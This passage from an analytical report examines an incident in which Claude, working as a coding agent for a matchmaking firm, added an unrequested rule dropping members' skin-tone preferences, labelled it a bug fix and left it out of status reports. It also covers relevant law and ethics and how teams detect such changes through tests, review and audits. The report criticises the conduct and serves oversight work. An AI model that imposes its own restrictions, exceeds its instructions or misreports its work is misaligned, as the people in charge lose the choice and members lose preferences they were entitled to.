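The written record is evidence that Claude was not trying to hide the change. Kozloski has conceded that the change appeared in a status line and a pull-request description, and the critic wrote that a person should decide. An agent trying to hide the restriction would have had good reason to keep it out of all these places. Claude may have disclosed the change only where few people would look, but an honest agent would tend to produce the same pattern, because pull-request descriptions are longer and more technical than messages to managers.

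Concealment would also have been hard to coordinate. Sub-agents work from written briefs and don't share their reasoning, so a joint plan to deceive Keeper would have had to pass through text that is probably in the logs. But copies of one model might independently make the same choice, and investigators would then have to look for the intention in each agent's own reasoning.

### Which log lines would tell these explanations apart

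The most valuable evidence Keeper could release is Claude's reasoning from when it shortened the Slack update, if that reasoning was saved. Reasoning such as "cut to four lines, details are in the pull request" would support the explanation that the skin-tone change was lost in summarizing. Reasoning such as "leave out skin tone, the lead will push back" would be strong evidence of concealment. The full draft would also help, by showing what else Claude cut. If Claude cut ten details, the omission of skin tone is unremarkable, but if it cut only that one, saving space is a poor explanation.

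Other records would help with the rest of the sequence:

| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| The planner's brief | Whether it included the instruction of 15 October. If it did, the planner overrode Keeper and was not filling a gap |
| The brief for the sub-agent that removed skin tone | Whether it gave the restriction as settled, which would make "bug fix" sincere, or told the sub-agent what to call the change |
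| The sub-agent's report to the main agent, with its time | Whether Claude already knew of the removal when it told the engineer to keep the preferences |
| Any compaction summaries | Whether the original instructions disappeared while the restriction survived |
| The text Claude had loaded on 19 November | Whether its notes about the dropped preferences were in front of it as it wrote the draft |

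A written plan to mislead the lead would be damning, but the lack of one wouldn't prove that Claude was innocent.

Keeper or Anthropic could get around this by repeating single steps. They could restore the text Claude had just before it shortened the update, have the same model shorten it 100 times, and count how often it leaves out skin tone. They could then replace skin tone with hair colour and repeat the test. If the model left out skin tone 60 times and hair colour 57 times, ordinary shortening would explain the omission. If the figures were 60 and 10, the subject must have influenced what Claude left out, whatever appeared in its reasoning.

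The researchers could test the bug fix the same way, by giving a new sub-agent the original brief and code and seeing whether it removes the preference and what it calls the change. They could then add the engineer's instruction of 15 October to the brief. If the sub-agent stopped to ask which instruction to follow, the fault was probably in the hand-off. If it still removed skin tone and called that a fix, a better brief wouldn't have protected Keeper's members.

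## Did Claude have grounds to object, and how should it have done so?

The planning sub-agent called ethnicity a protected trait, and Faisal reports that the rules Claude added to Keeper's production code classified skin tone as a protected field. If the law forbids matchmakers from using such preferences, Claude had a strong reason to object. If the law allows it, Claude might still have had an ethical reason. But a good reason to object doesn't entitle an agent to change the job without saying so, and AI companies' published rules for their models are fairly clear about that.

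### What the law protects

US civil rights laws list colour separately from race. An employer who favours lighter-skinned Black applicants over darker-skinned ones can break the law even though all the applicants are Black. The critic sub-agent therefore had some basis for treating skin tone like ethnicity.

However, these laws apply only to certain activities. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers employment, the Fair Housing Act covers the sale and rental of homes, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers lending. Title II of the 1964 act covers public accommodations, such as hotels, restaurants and theatres. None of them governs whom a person dates or marries. When the Supreme Court struck down bans on interracial marriage in *Loving v. Virginia* (1967), it wrote that the freedom to marry, "or not marry, a person of another race resides with the individual".

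A matchmaking company helps its customers make that choice. A similar issue arose in a court case about Roommate.com, a website that asked people about their sex, their sexual orientation and whether children would live with them, and matched them on the answers. A federal appeals court decided in 2012 that the Fair Housing Act doesn't cover a person's choice of roommate, so the site could lawfully help people choose. The case concerned housing rather than dating, and race was not one of the traits at issue. But the reasoning suggests that if members may lawfully choose partners by skin tone, it is hard to accuse a company of discrimination when it only acts on their wishes.

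"Protected trait" was therefore a correct label for skin tone, but the label didn't make the engineer's request unlawful. Developers of hiring and lending software commonly keep race out of their models as a precaution, and the planner may have done the same in matchmaking, where the law doesn't require it.

### Where a matchmaker can still break the law

A dating company can break the law by discriminating against its own customers. Section 1981, a federal law dating from 1866, gives people of every race the same right to make contracts. A matchmaker that turned away Black customers or charged them more would violate it. Some state laws go further, such as California's Unruh Civil Rights Act, which applies to businesses of every kind.

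The best-known discrimination cases against dating services concern sexual orientation and age:

- eHarmony matched only men with women. A gay man complained to New Jersey's civil rights agency, and in 2008 the company settled by agreeing to start a service for same-sex couples.
- Spark Networks, which ran ChristianMingle, let members search only for the opposite sex. Two gay men sued in California, and the company agreed in 2016 to change its sites.
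- Tinder charged users aged 30 or over more for its premium service. A California appeals court ruled in 2018 that this pricing, as the plaintiff described it, broke the Unruh Act.

Each case concerned a company that had shut customers out or charged them more, not another member's preferences. Keeper's prices may therefore carry more legal risk in California than its skin-tone preferences. Women can use Keeper free while men pay, and California's Supreme Court ruled in 1985 that sex-based discounts at car washes and a nightclub violated the act.

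The request to use both people's ethnicities as inputs was also riskier than honouring written wishes. Suppose the attraction model gives every man in one ethnic group a lower score. A man in that group would pay the same fee as other men but wait longer for a match, even with women who never mentioned ethnicity. He could argue that Keeper itself, rather than another member, had treated him differently because of race. Keeper could reply that the model only predicts what other members will like. It isn't clear which argument a court would accept, so a careful lawyer would want to review the feature before release. The planner was right to want leadership's approval for it.

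In a similar case, BuzzFeed News reported in 2016 that the dating app Coffee Meets Bagel tended to suggest people of a user's own ethnicity even when the user had stated no preference. The company explained that, in its data, such users still favoured their own group. It may have predicted their preferences accurately, but they hadn't asked to be matched by ethnicity.

By discarding members' wishes, the filter reduced Keeper's already small risk under discrimination law but created a new one under consumer law. Keeper tells free members that a match is "guaranteed to meet your preferences" and advertises that it can "filter on any preference you can name". US law bans deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the ban, doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. By Kozloski's account Keeper didn't know about the filter, and a regulator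 might well take that into account. In 2025 Match, one of the largest dating companies, agreed to pay $14 million to settle the commission's claims, one of which concerned a misleading guarantee.

### Data about race in Britain and the EU

Keeper operates in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Britain's Equality Act 2010 defines race to include colour and forbids companies from discriminating against the people they serve. Like the American laws, it does not restrict an individual's choice of partner.

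British data-protection law is stricter. The UK GDPR, Britain's version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, bars companies from using data that reveal racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies. The most useful exception for a dating service is explicit consent, which has to be for a specific purpose. A member who states an ethnicity so that other members can consider it hasn't necessarily agreed to let Keeper use it to predict everybody's tastes. This was another good reason to ask before adding ethnicity as an input.

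Regulators enforce such rules against dating services. In 2021 Norway, which applies the EU regulation, fined the dating app Grindr 65 million kroner for sharing users' data with advertisers without valid consent. Grindr is for gay, bisexual and transgender people, and the regulator reasoned that merely using it suggests a person's sexual orientation, which the law protects as strictly as ethnicity.

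The EU's AI Act would matter if Keeper expanded there. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that use people's biometric data, such as measurements of the face, to infer their race. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The act's preamble gives sorting images by hair or eye colour as an example of what the ban doesn't cover, but doesn't mention skin tone. Keeper uses AI vision models to check photographs against members' preferences about looks. In the EU, it could be fairly confident that checking for blue eyes was legal, but it would need legal advice before checking for light skin, and it should not have software guess anyone's ethnicity from their face.

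An agent that knew all this would have had good reason to question the use of ethnicity as an input and the use of photographs, but much less reason to delete what a member had written.

### Members' wishes and racial exclusion

Claude could also have objected on ethical grounds, and here people disagree more than the law does.

One reason to honour these preferences is that marriage is about as personal a choice as anyone makes. Another is that preferences about ethnicity matter most to people who would otherwise rarely meet anyone of their own background. Suppose a member belongs to a group that makes up 5% of the pool and wants a spouse who shares their language, religion or family customs. If Keeper ignored that wish, the member would need 20 introductions on average to meet one such person, which would take more than three years at one introduction every two months.

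This argument supports ethnicity preferences better than skin-tone preferences, because skin tone is a poor guide to a person's language or customs. A preference for light skin can also reflect colourism, a bias towards lighter skin that exists within many ethnic groups as well as between them. It is therefore consistent to accept a Tamil member's wish for a Tamil spouse but be troubled by the same member's wish for a fair-skinned one.

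The case against skin-tone preferences is that many individual choices can add up to exclusion. *What Makes You Click?* (Hitsch, Hortaçsu and Ariely, 2010) used records from an American dating site to estimate how much extra income would make up for a difference in race. A Black man would have needed to earn $154,000 more a year than a white man to appeal equally to a white woman, and an Asian man $247,000 more. Few men on the site earned close to that much, so the exact sums mean little, but they suggest that money could hardly make up for the difference.

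People may also accept a wider range of partners than their stated or habitual preferences suggest. *The Limits of Racial Prejudice* (Lewis, 2013) studied messages among 126,134 OkCupid users. Most users wrote mainly to people of their own race, but they were at least as likely to cross racial lines when replying as when writing first. Users who replied to a message from someone of another race then started more interracial exchanges than they otherwise would have. A filter prevents that first message, but the finding may apply less strongly to Keeper members. OkCupid users lost nothing by replying, whereas a Keeper member who calls a trait "very important" has already thought about it.

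Preferences also vary with where people live. *Who Americans filter out on dating sites* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study that found fewer interracial marriages and more same-race dating preferences in US states with historically higher rates of infectious disease. A comparison between states can't show what caused the difference, or what any one member would want if they lived elsewhere. But the finding fits the view that such preferences partly depend on a person's surroundings, which makes it harder to treat them as beyond criticism.

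The effect of stated preferences on other members depends on how many people have them. About 23% of the men on Keeper name a preferred ethnicity. Suppose 1,000 men would otherwise suit a particular woman, and 90% of those with a preference name an ethnicity other than hers. If Keeper treats these preferences as strict requirements, she loses 207 potential matches and keeps 793. An attraction model that used ethnicity as an input could lower her score with all 1,000. Someone worried about exclusion should therefore worry more about the machine-learning lead's request than about the written preferences that Claude's code discarded.

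Dating companies have disagreed about whether to let users filter by ethnicity or skin tone. On 1 June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Grindr announced that it would remove its ethnicity filter. Hinge kept its own, arguing that removing it would take power away from minority users looking for partners with a similar background. A closer parallel to Keeper is Shaadi.com, an Indian matrimonial site that removed a skin-tone filter that same month after users petitioned against it.

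If Claude hesitated over skin tone, it had some reason to, since Shaadi.com, a large matchmaking company, had dropped the same feature six years earlier. But Shaadi.com's owners made that decision and their customers heard about it, whereas nobody with authority at Keeper had decided to drop the feature.

### What AI companies tell their models to do

Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution. The 84-page text announced in January 2026 relies on "good judgment" and "ethical character" more than on a list of rules, according to Sibarium (2026), in *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’*. It allows Claude to decline work it judges sufficiently unethical, as a conscientious objector would. Claude need not always give reasons, but it must be open about declining. The constitution forbids it to deliver a "watered-down result while pretending to do otherwise", which it calls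 a form of dishonesty. It also holds Claude to the habits of a good professional, including staying within the scope of the job, being honest about what one did and didn't do, and flagging a plan that seems mistaken while respecting the final decision of the person in charge.

The constitution also says that Claude should treat what sub-agents send back as information, not as instructions from someone in charge. The main agent could therefore weigh the critic's comment on skin tone against the engineer's request, or pass it on to the engineer, but the comment gave Claude no authority to set the request aside.

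OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, gives its models less room for moral judgement. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, explains that OpenAI does not want its models to pursue the benefit of humanity autonomously. They should follow a chain of command, with the Spec first and then instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. If models instead chose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Kozloski accuses Anthropic of more or less that when he complains of its "ideology" in a customer's product.

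OpenAI's October update, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, allows somewhat more judgement. It says that models should use judgement where instructions "don't explicitly address" a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. By that standard, Claude had room for judgement when it added ethnicity as an input, because nobody had told it how to handle sensitive data, but not over skin tone, which the engineer had named.

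Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes several passages from the updated Spec that bear on Keeper. A model may point out consequences that a user has overlooked, but it may not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually choose "as a decision the user has already made". Claude's log entry of 22 October, which kept the restriction in force unless the machine-learning lead objected, came close to doing that. Under the update, models also may not get round restrictions through delegation or indirect action, so having a sub-agent make the edit wouldn't excuse the main agent. Models should also control and communicate side effects, although the update lets users override this requirement. The loss of the eye-colour preferences was a side effect, and Keeper hadn't waived the requirement.

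Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should be truthful about what they know, what they do and what they are uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). They should also follow relevant social and professional norms, which could justify raising a concern about race.

In September 2026, Microsoft released a 37-page draft code of conduct for its own models (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The code is mainly intended to keep people in control of very powerful AI, and it is meant to guide development from 2027. It bars models from hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). It also requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes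 Human Control*), which suggests that Microsoft prefers a visible failure to a result that only looks finished.

Only the constitution applies to Claude, but the other two documents show that a company with a different approach to ethics would reach a similar conclusion about concealment. All three describe what the companies want, and models can fall short of it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the Model Spec as a "north star" that OpenAI is continually refining its systems to follow more closely. So if Claude breached the constitution at Keeper, that wouldn't show that Anthropic wanted it to.

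### Four things Claude could have done

| Act | What Keeper would have known | How it fares under the published rules |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | The requested preferences are in the model | Acceptable if the work is lawful |
| Comply and voice a concern | The same, and that Claude sees a problem | Fits Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules best |
| Refuse openly | Which part Claude will not write | Anthropic allows it for serious objections; OpenAI's rules make it harder to justify |
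| Restrict and say little | That the work is finished, unless they read the right file | Fails under all three |

It is hard to fault an agent for simply complying when asked to apply members' written wishes, which are lawful and which Keeper had promised to follow. Simply complying is less satisfactory when the code uses ethnicity as an input. An experienced engineer would probably have mentioned the legal risk of doing so, and an agent that knew of the risk should do the same.

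On 20 October, Claude could have written two sentences saying that the model might now lower some groups' scores even with members who had stated no preference, and that Keeper should ask a lawyer before release. It could then have built the feature anyway, or finished everything else and held back that one input until somebody answered. The plan's requirement for leadership's approval would have been reasonable if Claude had asked leadership and left members' preferences unchanged in the meantime.

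Refusing openly would have been heavy-handed, since the feature is lawful and many dating services offer some form of it. It might have annoyed Kozloski just as much. But Keeper could have had the code written another way, and members would have lost nothing.

Restricting the model and saying little took that choice away from Keeper. If skin-tone preferences are harmless, members lost something they were entitled to ask for. Even if the preferences are wrong, Keeper's leaders still didn't learn that there was an ethical question to consider, and the company began work on restoring the preferences once it found out about the restriction. Saying little also left the agent's errors uncorrected, since an engineer who knew about the rule would probably have noticed that it deleted eye colour as well.

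Anthropic has good reason to insist on openness even where Claude's objection is correct. Somebody who considers skin-tone matching seriously harmful might argue that a hidden restriction prevents some harm, whereas open refusal achieves nothing because the customer gives the job to another model. This argument has some force if the harm is grave enough. But it would justify hidden restrictions whenever a model felt sure of its moral view, including when the model was mistaken, and the people affected would have no way to find out and correct the mistake. Copies of Claude work for many companies, so a mistaken conviction could spread through all of their software at once.

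The verdict on the fourth act doesn't depend on bad intent. If the coding sub-agent believed it was fixing a bug, it wasn't being dishonest, but the main agent would still have gone beyond its instructions and given Keeper inaccurate reports.

### Was the pull-request description enough?

Kozloski concedes that the removal appeared in a pull-request description. A defender of Claude can fairly argue that if the description made clear that the model would no longer use skin tone, Claude told someone who could have stopped the change, and that person approved it.

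The strength of this defence depends on wording that Keeper hasn't published. A clear description would have said that the change reversed the instruction of 15 October.

Even a clear pull request description would have informed only the reviewer. The sub-agent's plan reserved the decision about ethnicity for leadership, but the Slack update left out skin tone and the draft of 19 November said that all stated preferences were working. The Federal Trade Commission sensibly holds that a disclosure in advertising can qualify a claim but can't correct one that it contradicts. By the same principle, describing the change accurately in a pull request wouldn't make it acceptable to tell leadership something false.

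In June, Anthropic apologised for Fable 5's hidden limits even though it had disclosed them in the system card, a long document. If that disclosure wasn't enough for Anthropic's customers, a line in a pull request was hardly enough for Keeper's leadership.

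## How can a team catch a change like this before it reaches customers?

Keeper's engineer named skin tone in a written message on 15 October, a week before a sub-agent removed it. Anyone who compared Claude's work with that message could have caught the change, and ordinary software practice offers several chances to make that comparison.

### Tests that come from the request

The earliest check is to have someone other than the agent turn the request into tests before the agent writes any code. At Keeper, the engineer could have written one test for each of the three traits in the message, and a fourth for an entry that combines two of them. For example, "Light skin and blue eyes, very important" should produce two records, one for each preference. The fourth test would have failed as soon as the filter was added. All four would take perhaps an hour to write and seconds to run.

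Tests won't catch the change if the agent based the expected outputs on its own rule, for example by setting "no record" as the correct result for this entry.

| Code | Agent's test (no record is correct) | Engineer's test (two records are correct) |
|---|---|---|
| With the filter | Pass | Fail |
| As Keeper asked | Fail | Pass |

The agent's test would also fail once an engineer restored the preference, and an agent told to make every test pass might then remove skin tone again. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) notes more generally that human-written tests reflect what developers intended, while wrong expectations in an agent's tests can lead it to make the wrong fixes.

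If nobody has time to write tests, a new session of the same model can write them from the written requirements. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, tried this on three small services, such as a room-booking system, using 46 deliberately faulty versions. Tests written by the agent that built each service caught 85.1% of the faults on average. A new session, which wrote its first tests before seeing the code, caught 95.4%. It used about 126,000 tokens per service (tokens are the short pieces of text by which AI companies charge). The builder's code was correct in every run, so the study doesn't show how well this works when the builder has misread its instructions, as Claude may have done at Keeper.

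The independent tests also raised false alarms. They would have blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs, even after the researchers corrected for an error in their own test software, so a person has to look at each failure. But the new session produced at least one question about the requirements in 91% of runs. If asked, Keeper's staff could have said within a minute whether to treat skin tone like ethnicity.

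The tests have to cover everything that matters. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents that chose their own checks delivered incomplete software, and agents with access to an outside checker passed its checks but neglected what the user had requested. A test for skin tone alone would therefore do little to catch the removal of a member's preference about body build. The team should also stop the agent from editing these tests, since Sion and April cite research in which agents often changed or bypassed tests that conflicted with their specification.

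### Reviewing the code against the instruction

The next opportunity to catch the change is in the pull request. A reviewer could compare the code with the message of 15 October and look for the lines that pass each trait to the attraction model. They would find none for skin tone, however the pull request described the change. This check takes a few minutes if the pull request links to the original message.

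Coding agents usually describe their changes accurately. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests and found a clear mismatch between description and code in 1.7% of them, and in 2.1% of bug fixes. At that rate, a company whose agents submit 200 bug fixes a month would get about four misleading descriptions. The true figure may well be higher, because the automatic score used to find mismatches missed 45% of those in a hand-labelled sample. Only 220 of the pull requests came from Claude Code.

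Gong and colleagues suggest that reviewers quickly check that the pull request contains code, that the description isn't too short for the amount of code, and that no template text remains in the description. Keeper's change could easily have passed all three checks. A reviewer needs to see the original request to notice that a "fix" reverses it.

Often no person reviews the code. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular public projects. Of the rest, AI alone reviewed 59% and humans alone reviewed 10%, so a person took part in reviewing only about 16% of the total. In projects that also had human-written pull requests, humans alone reviewed 8% of the reviewed agent work and 25% of the reviewed human work. Private companies may be stricter, and a person can read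 a change without leaving a comment. Antipov reports that Keeper's change of 6 November passed review but doesn't say whether the reviewer was a person.

An AI reviewer is cheap and fairly good at catching bugs. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, gave review agents 1,000 past pull requests from open-source projects, each with a bug that people eventually found. The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9% of the bugs within its first five comments. Each review cost about $3 and took about ten minutes. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the code was merged, and the agent and human reviewers together would have caught 82.1%.

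However, a change like Keeper's is hard for such a reviewer to catch. The odds that an agent caught a bug were about half as high in a bug fix as in a new feature. An agent that caught 70% of the bugs in new features, for example, would catch about 55% in comparable bug fixes. Yang and colleagues suspect that the agent concentrates on whether the fix works. They also found agents that believed misleading descriptions. Performance fell by up to 25.5% on a large company's private code, where finding bugs more often required knowledge from outside the changed lines. To judge Keeper's change, a reviewer would likewise need to know whether Keeper wants to use skin tone. A team should therefore give the AI reviewer the original instruction, and could hold back the description until the reviewer has reported what the code does.

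Review time is limited, so it makes sense to save the full comparison for changes that affect what customers asked for. Developers already spend 10–15% of their time on code review, according to *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), which also cites a finding that they leave roughly 60–70% of AI reviewers' comments unresolved. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds to review AI-written code than human-written code. The team should also run the comparison when its own engineers write such changes, since *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found no sign that merged agent code carries a higher risk of bugs than human code.

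### Searching for new restrictions

A reviewer can also search the newly added lines for words such as "protected", "blocked", "exclude", "ignore" and "unless approved". A search for "protected" might well have turned up the "protected field" rules that Faisal describes in Keeper's production code. The search takes seconds, but reading the results takes longer because ordinary code often excludes things, such as temporary files or deleted accounts. For each result, the reviewer should ask who requested the restriction, and treat it as a proposal if nobody did.

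The search should include the agent's plans, notes and instruction files, where Keeper's restriction existed before it reached the code. Antipov argues that changes to instruction files need checks as strict as those on ordinary programmers' work.

Some restrictions contain none of these words. An instruction in the code to "use hair, eyes and build" excludes skin tone without mentioning it. So the reviewer should also look for new lists of permitted items and compare them with the request.

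### Comparing what members wrote with what the system kept

Before release, the team can run the old and new versions of the code on the same members and list everyone for whom the new version keeps fewer preferences. If the old version handled skin tone correctly, the list would include every member who lost a skin-tone preference. The comparison can be mostly automated, but someone has to separate intended changes from mistakes. Comparing stored preferences is better than comparing final rankings, because almost any adjustment to the model moves some candidates up or down. The loss would barely change an average accuracy score.

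If there is no reliable old version, a person can check a random sample. Suppose the filter affects 6.5% of members with written look preferences, as Keeper estimated. Each member in the sample then has a 93.5% chance of being unaffected, and the chance that a sample of n members contains at least one affected member is:

1 − (1 − 0.065)^n

Checking ten members gives a 49% chance of finding at least one who was affected, and checking 45 gives a 95% chance. Members who also lost unrelated traits make up about a quarter of the 6.5%, or roughly 1.6%, so the reviewer would need to check about 183 members for a 95% chance of finding one of them. At two minutes each, 45 members take an hour and a half and 183 take just over six hours.

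The sample has to come from members who wrote something about looks. If only half of all members had done so, a sample from the whole membership would need 91 people instead of 45.

The reviewer must also compare each member's own words with the records the system kept, not with the ranked list of candidates. The fault is obvious when a member wrote "light skin and blue eyes" and the record is blank, but real entries are longer, and tired reviewers miss things. If the reviewer noticed only 80% of the losses, the sample would have to grow from 45 to 57.

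A reviewer who suspects a trait was dropped can choose five members who mentioned it and finish in ten minutes. The random sample is meant to catch losses that nobody suspects.

### Asking the agent for its own rules

Pearl quotes Arbus's advice to users: "You can ask Claude to review and remove rules it made for itself". A team can do this every week during a long job, and doing so might have worked at Keeper as early as 20 October, before any code had changed. The team should ask the agent to list every rule it is following, the message or file each one came from, and who approved it. A truthful answer at Keeper would have listed the block on ethnicity and skin tone, with a sub-agent's plan as its source and no approver.

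This takes a few minutes, but the answer may be incomplete. The main agent may not know what its sub-agents have added, and Claude's reports to Keeper were already unreliable. A person should look up the source the agent gives for each rule and read the notes files directly. Deleting a rule from the notes does not remove any code the agent has already written from it, so the engineer also has to ask for that code and run the tests again.

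Progress reports need a similar check against the record. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compared agents' final messages with their command logs to look for runs in which an agent claimed tests had passed without running any, or deleted something important without mentioning it. A script can do much of this comparison. A manager who received the November draft could also have asked for the test result for each preference listed as working.

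The same study found that agents rarely took a shortcut and reported the job as done. Most of the 14 set-ups never did so in 12 runs, but an agent that does this 22% of the time still has a 5% chance of going 12 runs without doing it.

### A fair audit by a second model

A company that suspects an agent's past work can have another model examine it, as Keeper did, but should avoid naming a culprit in the question. A neutral prompt would be: "List every change that makes the program behave differently from the written request. Quote the request and the code. If there are none, say so." The team should also remove authors' names and include human-written changes alongside the agent's. Neutral wording matters because some models defer to a confident user. In the *Low-Cost Assays* tests, when the user insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted, Gemini 3.5 Flash always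 went along without mentioning the contradiction, while Claude Code never did so.

The team also needs to measure how good the auditor is. In a copy of the code, an engineer plants known faults, such as a filter that drops one trait or a weight with the wrong sign. The engineer then mixes these with the changes under suspicion and with unaltered changes that people have already checked carefully against the requests. The auditor should not know which are which.

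Suppose the auditor finds 16 of 20 planted faults and wrongly flags 5 of 100 sound changes. It then flags 27 of 300 changes by the suspected agent. If x of the 300 are really faulty, the auditor should flag 80% of those and 5% of the others:

0.8x + 0.05(300 − x) = 27

This gives x = 16. About 13 of the 27 findings are probably real and the other 14 are false alarms, and the auditor has missed about three faults. These are rough estimates, because 20 planted faults are too few to measure the detection rate precisely, and real faults may be harder to spot than planted ones.

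People then have to check each finding by comparing the request with the code and running an example. They should not know which model or person wrote the change. Checking the 48 findings in this example would take 16 hours at 20 minutes each. Having a model read all 420 changes would cost about $1,250 at the price Yang and colleagues report. A confirmed finding shows that the code departs from the request but doesn't explain why.

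A model from another company is not necessarily a better auditor. When Sion and April replaced the new Claude session with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it caught 85.1% of the faults, no more than the builder's own tests. They compared only one pair of models, so a company would do better to test two or three models on its planted faults and choose the best one.
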